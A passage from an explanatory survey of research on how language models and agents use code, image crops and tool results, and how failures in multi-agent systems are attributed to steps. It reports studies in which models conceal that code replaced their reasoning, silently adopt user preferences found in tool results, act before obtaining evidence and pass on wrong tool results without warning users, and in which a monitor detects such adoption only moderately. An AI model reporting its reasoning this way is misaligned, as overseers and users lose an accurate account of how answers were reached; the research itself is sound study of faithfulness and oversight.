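According to the paper's summary, code raises accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but reasoning "consistently deteriorates", and solutions without code win up to 41.5% more often. These two figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is for o4-mini, while the 41.5% (a ratio of 58.6 to 41.4) is for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose most for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the only two models whose solutions with code GPT-5 did not judge worse. On this measure, there is little sign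 that large gains in accuracy come with worse reasoning.

Another measure supports the researchers better. With code, all seven models left out more of the steps in the reference solutions, by between 0.7 and 5 percentage points. Mistakes in algebra and arithmetic became less common, while faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and wrong strategies became more common for nearly every model. In general, the more times a model ran code, the more steps it left out and the more GPT-5 preferred solutions without code. The code may be the cause, but harder problems may both lead a model to run more code and leave more room for gaps in the argument.

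One of the published solutions has such a gap. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all the pairings for starting numbers up to some limit. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini concluded that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are the only solutions, but the script can't rule out others beyond the limit it searched.

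A short argument can. If the smallest number is $n$, the two products that are added together come to at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$, and the third is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$. A solution therefore needs

$$2n^2 + 6n + 2 \le n^2 + 9n + 20$$

which simplifies to $(n-6)(n+3) \le 0$, so $n$ can't be more than 6. With that line added, a script that checks only the first six starting numbers completes a proof. The code was sound, and what the solution lacked was a reason to stop searching.

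### Training a model to show more of the argument

One of the two remedies Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried on GPT-4.1 was a sentence in the prompt telling it to treat code results only as hints. In 52.7% of comparisons, GPT-5 judged the resulting solutions better than those from the ordinary version with code, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The other was direct preference optimisation, the training method from the rubric experiments. The preferred examples were solutions written with the extra sentence in the prompt. For the rejected examples, GPT-4.1 rewrote part of each solution to rely on code output and skip steps, while keeping the same results. After training, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a gain of only six problems out of 1,000. A separate model that scores solutions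 step by step rated the trained version slightly lower than the untrained one (83.3% compared with 85.9%).

These ratings depend heavily on the judges. GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions (including its own), counted the missing steps and classified the errors. In a check of 40 problems, both human annotators agreed with only 76% of its choices of problems where code was useful but not enough. Counting missing steps also penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference. The step-by-step scorer gave GPT-4.1-mini 93% and GPT-5 57.5% without code, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

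Even a perfect judge of proofs would not be measuring faithfulness. Gemini's solution about the six integers is an incomplete proof, but it states that a script found the answer. A model that ran the same search and then wrote a polished derivation would get a better mark, even though its account of how it found the answer would be less faithful. Training on fuller derivations with the same results could encourage this. The researchers also read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as suspicious and found that code had replaced reasoning in just over half. Weaker models often revealed this with phrases such as "let's verify programmatically", while GPT-5 tended to use the code's result without saying so.

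### Counting vegetables

Another of Gao and colleagues' examples shows the division of labour clearly. The question is how many vegetables someone has if they have a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges. In the solved example, the program lists the vegetables with their quantities, includes a comment that the furniture and fridges are left out, and adds up the list. Codex answered 96.7% of such questions correctly with programs of this kind, compared with 73.0% when it reasoned in prose.

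The model decides what counts as a vegetable, and Python adds 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2. If the list had included tomatoes, Python would have added whatever number the model assigned to them. Code moves the calculation out of the model, but the model still chooses the quantities and how they relate. If the result is returned to the model, the model also chooses whether to use it.

For the customer with the leaking kettle, a program could reliably work out that 41 days is less than a year. But her refund would still depend on whether the model wrote `faulty = True` or `faulty = False`, just as it depended on what the model entered in the refund form.

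## Tool results that are fetched but not used

In mathematics, models sometimes ignored correct output from a program they had chosen to run. Similarly, a model that crops or zooms into part of an image before answering a question about it may ignore the result, though people who see the crop will naturally assume that the answer came from it.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the crops were relevant to the questions in V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. They gave GPT-4o each crop and its question, without the model's reasoning, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted a whole run as faithful if at least one crop was relevant.

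Even by this generous standard, only 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes, an open-weight model trained to crop images, came with a relevant crop. The figure was 43% for Pixel-Reasoner, a similar model. Many of the questions don't need a crop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has no cropping tool, gets 75% of the questions right from the whole photograph.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for crops that another model judged useful.

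| Model | Correct on V* | Correct, with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% |

About 80% of CodeV's correct answers therefore came with a relevant crop. The reward probably helped, but the paper doesn't give this figure for a version of CodeV trained without it, so other differences in training may also have contributed. The judge in training also checked for almost the same thing as the judge in the test. On much larger images, CodeV answered 71% of the questions correctly, but gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on only 13%.

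A model can also make a relevant crop and then not use it. To test this, the team spoiled every crop on V* by masking it, removing it, or replacing it with noise or a different part of the picture. CodeV's final answer changed in only 8 to 10% of runs, and the other two models' answers changed in 1 to 6%. CodeV's written reasoning changed much more often than its answer, in 79 to 90% of runs. It often responded to a spoiled crop by answering without one.

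### An answer before and after each call

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how individual tool calls affected an agent's answers. The agent used Qwen3-VL-30B and had six tools, including text recognition, object detection and cropping. The team made the agent answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% left the answer unchanged.

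A result that leaves the answer unchanged may still confirm it or matter in a later step. But many of the calls seem to have been unnecessary. A small classifier that blocked calls it predicted would be unhelpful reduced the average from 2.73 calls per question to 1.02, with little change in accuracy.

The team also had a language model check a sample of tool results against the images. In 309 cases, the result was wrong and the agent's answer had been right. The answer became wrong in 43 of them, or 14%. This is a rough estimate, because two runs of the checker disagreed on 35% of the results. It also doesn't show that the errors caused the changes. Across all calls, 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the rate must be higher among calls where the answer was right to begin with, so the 14% may be no higher than usual.

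A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that a false tool result can overturn a correct judgement. Liu and colleagues chose objects that were definitely in a picture and replaced an object detector's report with a line of text. When the text reported the object, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the text falsely reported that nothing had been found, the probability fell to 0.142 for the same picture. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the probability only to 0.461.

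### Changing only what the tool returns

Between the forced answers before and after a call, two things happen: the model makes the call, and it receives a result. To isolate the effect of the result, a researcher can keep the run identical up to and including the call, and change only what comes back. If $h$ is the run so far, $o$ the real result and $o'$ the altered one, the effect on an answer $y$ is

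$$p(y \mid h, o) - p(y \mid h, o')$$

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to text search by deleting one of the ten documents in a search result and replaying the run from that point. Because sampling is random, a researcher has to repeat the replay or hold the randomness fixed.

Suppose the refund assistant calls a tool that fetches a technician's report on the leaking kettle. The customer has already described the leak in her message. Here is what three different assistants might do with three possible reports:

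| Report returned | Ignores it | Uses it | Over-trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle: leak confirmed | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Kettle: no fault found | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Toaster: no fault found | Approve | Fetch the right report | Refuse |

If the tool works properly, the report confirms the leak and all three assistants approve the refund, so their logs are identical. Changing the report to "no fault found" reveals which assistant ignores it, because that assistant still approves the refund. Distinguishing the assistant that uses the report sensibly from the one that trusts it too much requires a report that a careful reader would reject, such as one about the wrong product, like a toaster.

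As with edited reasoning, an unchanged answer is still slightly ambiguous, because the assistant may have considered the report but relied on the customer's description instead.

### Crops that raise confidence whatever they show

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran this kind of test on image models. After a call, they replaced the real crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right option:

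$$g = p(\text{right option}) - p(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

The table shows the average change in $g$ from just before the call, for V* questions.

| Model | After the real crop | After an irrelevant crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.412 | +0.359 |
| Mini-o3 | +0.113 | +0.051 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.200 | +0.001 |

DeepEyes favoured the right answer much more strongly after a crop, but the increase was almost as large when the crop showed the wrong place. Comparing its answers before and after the call would have made the whole increase seem to come from the crop's content. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increase depended entirely on what the crop showed, but 64% of its calls came when $g$ was already above 0.95, and those calls barely raised it. In its other calls, the real crop raised $g$ by an average of 0.55 more than an irrelevant one.

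Wang and colleagues also replaced every crop throughout a run. DeepEyes's accuracy on V* barely changed (83.3% to 83.8%), while Mini-o3's fell from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.1% to 30.4%. These drops overstate how much the two models relied on the crops, because both often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept requesting another until they ran out of calls, as Mini-o3 did in 85% of its runs. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so missing evidence probably accounts for much of the rest.

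Whether a model uses a crop also depends on whether it needs one. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about details that nearly always take up less than 1% of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 56% right with real crops, 16% with no cropping tool, and 12% when every crop came back black. GPT-5.4 got 31%, 14% and 8%. Both models clearly depend on their crops when the question is hard enough. But a black image is an obvious fault, so the test doesn't show whether they would rely on a misleading crop.

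### Wrong results in place of right answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models for over-trust in their tools. The models could use web search, a program that ran code, or a sub-agent (another language model) that summarised documents. The researchers altered only the part of the result that mattered to the answer. In a search for the current German chancellor, for example, they replaced the name with that of a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz.

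The adoption rate is how often the altered content reached the final answer. A high rate doesn't prove over-trust, because a search is meant to find things the model doesn't know. The override rate is more informative because it measures adoption only on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
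| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Even an override can be reasonable, since a model that remembers who the chancellor was should usually believe a newer source. But search results also overrode more than half of the correct answers about facts that never change, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. When the altered results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models still adopted it 12.6% of the time. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible wrong results about half the time, with override rates of 33 to 40%.

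The models often noticed the problem. In 88% of the runs where Qwen3-30B's reasoning version adopted a wrong number from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict, and in 73% it gave the correct value. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong search or code result included a warning to the user. Asking six models to verify conflicting results with further calls modestly lowered their average adoption of wrong results, from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code.

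The same six models were also much more likely to adopt a wrong calculation when the code tool returned it (40.2%) than when the user supplied the same output (1.8%). This doesn't prove that models trust tools more than people, because the two set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call. But a test that puts wrong information in the user's message can miss a serious weakness in tool use.

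### Worse than having no evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares giving an agent misleading tool results with giving it none. The agent's instructions and available actions stayed the same, and only the returned text changed. Scores are out of 100.

| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-step questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
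| GPT-4o, two-step questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sums with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

When the misleading text came only at the start and later searches worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1 on the two-step questions.

The paper's title suggests that the agents believed what they read. That could explain the calculator result, but probably not the others. In the misleading condition, the tool in the first three rows returned paragraphs from the wrong pages, which would give an agent little reason to reach the wrong verdict on a claim so consistently. A score of 11% is far worse than guessing between true and false, so many runs may have ended without a verdict.

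*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, supports this explanation. The team gave seven agents a search tool that in some runs returned only paragraphs about other questions. The agents had eight actions in which to search and answer. In a separate copy of the conversation, the team asked them whether each result was useful. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions.

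Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of the 284 questions on which it reached that point. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right and 170 wrong, so continuing to search wasn't absurd. The basic instructions also mentioned neither the limit nor a penalty for not answering. But when the researchers told the smaller models about both, the models answered only at the deadline. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

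To test whether the agents' judgements affected when they stopped, the team compared runs at the same step:

$$\Delta = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

An agent that gives up as useless results accumulate should have a positive $\Delta$. For the four open-weight models, $\Delta$ was slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.11. This may be partly because an agent with one useful result has something to base an answer on. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, with +0.12 on a similar measure. When the surrounding software required Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results in a row, its average success across working and failing tools rose from 50% to 60%.

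These agents read the results and judged them correctly, but their judgements had little effect on what they did next. Asking an agent to assess a source is therefore a poor way to predict whether the agent will stop using it.

### Preferences found in a tool's result

A tool can also return information that influences the answer even when nobody asked the model to use it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* tests this on 15 open-weight reasoning models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the model was asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and was also given material suggesting the user's political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result. It was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browser history.

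The researchers counted an adopted preference as stated only if the reasoning expressed an intention to tailor the answer to it. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $S$ the share of those whose reasoning states the intention, then

$$\text{unstated adoption} = F(1 - S)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning says so in 60% of them, unstated adoption is 20%.

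In all 15 models, unstated adoption was higher when the preference came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points overall and by 6 to 17 points among the five largest models. It was also usually higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

As in the hint experiments, some answers may have matched by chance. Average $F$ was between 43 and 58% in the four conditions, and every scenario had two opposing preferences. The researchers limited this problem by excluding scenarios where the model took a firm position without seeing any preference, but they couldn't eliminate it.

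They also told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message.

An outside monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, detected adopted preferences moderately well, ranking a case with an adopted preference above a case without one 71 to 73% of the time. Reading the reasoning helped it slightly when the preference was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

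The researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation, so the models hadn't chosen to call a tool, and each test involved only one call. The results don't show that the models were hiding anything. But a company that checks its assistant only by planting hints in customers' messages would probably overestimate how openly the assistant reports what it finds in customers' records.

### What a log of tool calls proves

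A log records what an agent requested, what came back, and when the agent acted. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *From Evidence to Action* to test whether agents had obtained the evidence they needed before acting. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. If it looks up charge C1 and then refunds C2, the log doesn't support the refund, even if both charges are for $49.99 and C2 really is a duplicate.

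The researchers tested ten combinations of a model and the software that ran it. In tasks that called for one action, the agent acted before it had all the required evidence in 37 to 67% of the runs in which it acted. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time.

They then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these tasks. The three combinations they tested acted less often, but still acted in 47 to 53% of runs, 66 in total. In 65 of those 66, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the missing record. An auditor who checked only for that call would have passed nearly all of them.

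The agents became more cautious, acting in only 14 to 23% of runs, when the requester told them that the missing record had already been checked and was fine. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the experiment doesn't establish why this happened.

Lin and colleagues say they measure observable support, not what the model relied on internally. A log can rule out some reasons for a decision. If the refund assistant approved the refund before it fetched the technician's report, and had no other access to it, the report can't have been the reason. If it fetched the report first, the log proves only that the information was available. The assistant may have used the report, ignored it, or been in a state where it would have accepted any report. The shop can start to tell these apart by rerunning the request with a different report.

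## Finding which component decided in a multi-step system

Rerunning a request with a different technician's report tests a tool result that someone already suspects. When several agents share the work and the outcome is wrong, there may be dozens of steps and no obvious one to test. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the step that caused the failure.

### Five steps to a refusal

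Suppose the shop splits its refund assistant into five agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. The customer with the leaking kettle writes in, the agents act in turn, and the system refuses her a refund. The last column shows the outcome if someone corrects that step and reruns the later agents.

| Agent | What it did | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Wrote "customer wants to return a kettle" | Mention the leak | Refund |
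| 2. Orders | Found the order, 41 days old | None needed | – |
| 3. Policy | Quoted both time limits correctly | None needed | – |
| 4. Decision | Assumed the kettle was unwanted and refused | Ask whether it is faulty | Refund |
| 5. Email | Told the customer | Explain the refusal better | Refusal |

A decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, researchers usually take the earliest. In the notation of Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ is the run after someone corrects step $i$, the target is

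$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

Steps 1 and 4 both qualify here, so the target is the earlier one, the intake agent's summary. Choosing the earliest step is only a way to break ties. The shop might do better to fix step 4, because a decision agent that asks about faults would also catch other poor summaries. Some runs have no decisive error, because either of two mistakes would have caused the failure on its own.

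### Naming the step from the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, a dataset called Who&When. It has 184 logs of failed runs, 58 from a hand-designed team of agents and 126 from teams that a program assembled. Experts discussed each log until they agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is defined by the result of a rerun, but the labels record what the experts thought a rerun would show.

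Naming the agent at fault is much easier than naming the step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-designed team and named the right agent 60% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time. These runs involve about six agents on average and can last 130 steps, so a model can easily name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original paper's step accuracy as 25.5% for the assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed one.

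Two methods from October 2026 do considerably better. Liao and colleagues use GPT-4o to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, trace the final mistake backwards, and shortlist up to four steps. Without rerunning the system, GPT-4o then judges whether repairing each shortlisted step would have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the log to an open-weight Qwen model and trains a small network to rank the steps using that model's activations.

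| Right step named | Hand-designed team | Assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | 33.3% | 45.4% |

There are only 58 runs from the hand-designed team, so the half-point difference in the first column amounts to less than one run. Even the best methods identify the wrong step in about two thirds of these runs.

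Scores are much higher on another benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. Its makers created 12,326 failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error. After training on part of this data, Jin and colleagues' method found the right step in 91% of the remaining runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 64% without this training. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them were near the maximum. Inserting the error makes the label far more certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself, and a trained method could learn what inserted errors look like.

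A method can also score well by exploiting where the labelled steps tend to fall. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined, and that its accuracy dropped to near chance only on failures where a replay had confirmed the decisive step. Sometimes no step is to blame because the task itself is defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates these defects from agents' errors. A developer who trains on failures could otherwise mistake the defects for bad behaviour.

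### Replaying a run with one action changed

Replay tests the definition directly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. They collected 62 recurring failures by their agents, all of which were small models. Another model read each failed run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The software restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue from there five times.

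An agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore also replayed the agent's own action $a_t$ from the same step, as a placebo, and subtracted its success rate from that of the replacement $a'$:

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success}(t, a') - \text{success}(t, a_t)$$

In the placebo test, replaying the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps was followed by success 27.7% of the time. Subtracting this rate was essential because a worthless diagnosis would otherwise have seemed to work in more than a quarter of attempts.

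The 13 models that made the diagnoses scored between 32 and 51 percentage points. xAI's Grok 4.7 came first, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model. Always blaming the last step didn't work here, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it could choose which step to change and 28 when it had to change the last one.

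One of the failed runs shows how several steps can qualify. The agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries, and the final check found that its email to him was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs:

| Step | Replacement action | Success after change | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
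| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changing step 43 worked best, and seven models found a version of the email that succeeded every time. Changing step 34, which comes earlier, also helped, succeeding three times in five. The yes-or-no definition of the decisive error doesn't settle whether that is enough for step 34 to count. Nobody tested most of the earlier steps. Canale and Soulis accept any step where a change works, but acknowledge that the failure may have begun at a different step.

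Testing every step would be expensive. Their failed runs averaged 66 steps. Suppose a researcher tries just one correction per step, with five continuations and five placebos each, and every continuation is as long as the rest of the original run. That takes

$$10 \times \frac{66 \times 65}{2} = 21{,}450$$

further agent steps to diagnose a single failure. A step may also have many possible corrections, and a failed one doesn't show that the others would fail. The researcher needs an environment that she can restore as well, and a real shop can't unsend an email.

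*AgenTracer* uses replay and inserted errors to label training data for an 8-billion-parameter model, which can then identify the deciding step from the log alone, without further replay. However, its step accuracy on Who&When was only 21% for the hand-designed team and 37% for the assembled ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that has the agent choose again at one step, measures how the outcomes change, and divides the credit among steps that interact, so nobody has to propose a correction. Its validation so far relies on synthetic cases where the right answer is known.

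A model that can explain a failure may still be poor at preventing one. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs in progress and replace at most one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45 points to 31. It tended to intervene early and have the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models they compared this way showed no clear difference.

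### Signals, policy and execution

Attribution would be easier if the system recorded its decisions separately from the text its models write. Wei Sun of IBM Research (not the author of the thesis on explanations) proposes this in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026). The design has three parts. Signals are estimates of things that matter to the decision, such as whether the system has enough information. A policy is an explicit rule that turns the signals into an action, and execution carries the action out. If $c$ contains the signals and everything else the policy can see, one general form of the policy is

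$$\delta(c) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}(c)} U(a, c)$$

where $\mathcal{F}(c)$ is the set of permitted actions and $U$ scores each one. A policy can also be a few if-then rules. Either way, the same signals always lead to the same action, even if a model produced the signals.

Suppose a customer asks the shop whether its policy covers a leak from the base of a kettle. The assistant can answer, ask her a question, or retrieve more of the policy. This invented example combines rules from two of Sun's experiments. The first signal, $d$, is the share of four required details that the customer has confirmed. The second estimates whether the retrieved passages are sufficient:

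$$p = 0.4s + 0.6j$$

Here $s$ measures how similar the passages are to the question, and $j$ is a model's estimate that they contain the answer. The policy is:

```
if d < 1:               ask
elif p >= 0.8:          answer
elif searches_left > 0: retrieve
else:                   answer
```

| Turn | $d$ | $s$ | $j$ | $p$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | – | – | – | Ask for the purchase date |
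| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.66 | Retrieve |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Answer |

If the final answer is wrong, the record helps locate the fault. The passages may never have contained the answer, in which case 0.95 was a bad signal. The signals may have been reasonable but the threshold too low for a question this important. Or the passages may have been right and the model misquoted them, which is an execution error.

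### Three experiments with small models

Sun mostly used Granite 4 micro, a small IBM model, and compared explicit policies with prompts that let the model choose the next action.

In the first experiment, the system had six turns to book a meeting from a request that lacked up to four details. The policy booked only when a model had marked all four details as confirmed, and otherwise asked for all the missing details at once. Sun repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3 8B.

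| Missing details | Granite, prompt | Granite, policy | Llama, prompt | Llama, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The prompt didn't include the policy's useful behaviors, such as asking for all the missing details together or always asking a question before retrying a failed booking. Part of the gap may therefore come from the policy's better procedure rather than from making the procedure explicit.

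The second experiment tests this better, because one version of the prompt described the decision logic. The system had to find a person among 200 from a partial description. The policy succeeded 100% of the time in all five scenarios. The prompt with the decision logic succeeded at least 95% of the time in four of them, but only 35% in the fifth. Sun attributes this gap to the policy's record of which candidates a failed visit had ruled out, which the prompted model lacked when it chose. If so, the policy's advantage there came from keeping better records. This explanation is uncertain, because Sun's example run has one question and two backtracks, while the results table reports averages of two questions and no backtracks.

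In the third experiment, the system had up to two chances to retrieve more passages before it stopped. For 50 questions, the first search missed the relevant passage but a later one would find it. The prompted model succeeded on 12 or 14% of these (the paper gives both figures). In 28 of its 44 failures, it wrote that the passages didn't contain the answer but still chose to stop. Deciding with a threshold on a model's estimate of whether the answer was present raised success to 86 or 88%. Combining this estimate with text similarity gave 94% in the main results, though a later table gives 88% for the same settings.

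These figures make the policy look better than it is. Success meant only that the answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages, so a rule that always used both extra searches would have scored 100% on these questions. The signals helped by avoiding unnecessary searches. On easy questions, the combined version averaged 0.84 extra searches instead of two.

### Faults that the record can locate

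The design was most useful for explaining Llama's 75% success rate in the calendar experiment. In the failures, only the meeting's duration was missing. The log showed a signal of 0.75, the correct missing detail, and the correct decision to ask, but the model that wrote the question asked about the date or time instead. These three logged values were enough to find the fault without a replay. When Sun changed only that model's instructions, success rose to 100%.

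Another failure was harder to attribute to one component. The request was to schedule a meeting with "the usual team". The model that checked the details marked the attendees as known, and the model that wrote the booking then copied "the usual team" into the list of names. Sun blames both models but picks the first as the one to fix. A stricter booking model might also have prevented the failure, so more than one component can count as deciding the outcome, just as more than one step can.

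The design also allows some replays with very little computation. Sun had saved the signals and passages from every round of retrieval, so testing a new threshold required no model calls. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased success on the 50 questions from 78% to 92%, but also increased the extra searches on easy questions from 0.66 to 1.16. An operator can use these results to choose a threshold. This works only while the new policy leads to situations that the record already covers. If the system asks a customer a different question under the new policy, the record won't contain her answer, and someone has to find out what it would have been.

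### Rules about beliefs

Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel (2026), in *Credo*, apply a similar idea to the settings of a pipeline. A developer fixes the order of the steps, for example retrieve, generate and verify. Credo's rules then change how each step runs. They act on beliefs, which are claims about the run stored with a value and a confidence. Two of the published rules amount to:

- If the question's complexity score is at least 0.25, with confidence of at least 0.7, use the largest model.
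- If the retrieved evidence is "incorrect", with confidence of at least 0.8, discard it along with any answer based on it, and search again by meaning instead of by keywords.

Lu and colleagues motivate this with 100 questions about companies' finances. A 12-billion-parameter model answered 43% correctly with keyword search and 64% with search by meaning, at similar cost. A fixed pipeline uses one setting for every question, while Credo can use the cheaper search for easy questions and switch when a belief triggers the change. The paper describes a demonstration but reports no accuracy for the adaptive system, so it doesn't show that the rules select good settings.

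Credo records every belief, every rule that fired and every change that followed. If a user gets a wrong profit margin, a developer can check whether the system judged the evidence irrelevant. Suppose it did, with a confidence of 0.75, but the rule that triggers a second search requires 0.8. The system would then have kept the results of the first search. The developer can lower the threshold and watch the second search run.

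### How much control the policy gives

Staff have real control over the policy in both designs. When models made the final decision, they often didn't follow edited rubrics, but a coded rule always applies its threshold. Staff can also forbid an action outright, such as refusing a refund before anyone has asked about faults.

They have much less control over the signals. In Sun's retrieval experiment, the combined version failed on three of the 50 questions. Both signals were high each time although the answer was missing, so giving one signal more weight wouldn't have helped. Credo's confidence scores can have the same problem, since a model may produce both the belief and the confidence in it. A policy will correctly apply its rule to a bad signal, as the program did when it refused the refund because the model had entered "faulty: no", and the log will contain the signal but not the reason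 for it.

Failure attribution is still somewhat easier, because the opaque part is now one model call with one output. Staff can change that call's input, as in the experiments with altered tool results, and compare the scores without running the rest of the system. But they also need to know what the score should have been. Sun knew which meeting details were missing because he had removed them, but a shop has no such list for its customers.

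A policy is less flexible than an agent that plans for itself. It can choose only among actions that somebody listed, using signals that somebody thought to measure. If the customer writes that she would rather have a new seal than a refund, an agent might offer her one, while the policy above can only answer her question, ask her another or search the policy again. Lu and colleagues note that such an agent can revise its plan after each result, which makes its behaviour hard to guarantee. They hope to automate the search for new rules, but have not yet done so. Sun expects better models to narrow some of the gaps in his experiments, and models far stronger than Granite 4 micro may need less help in choosing the next action.
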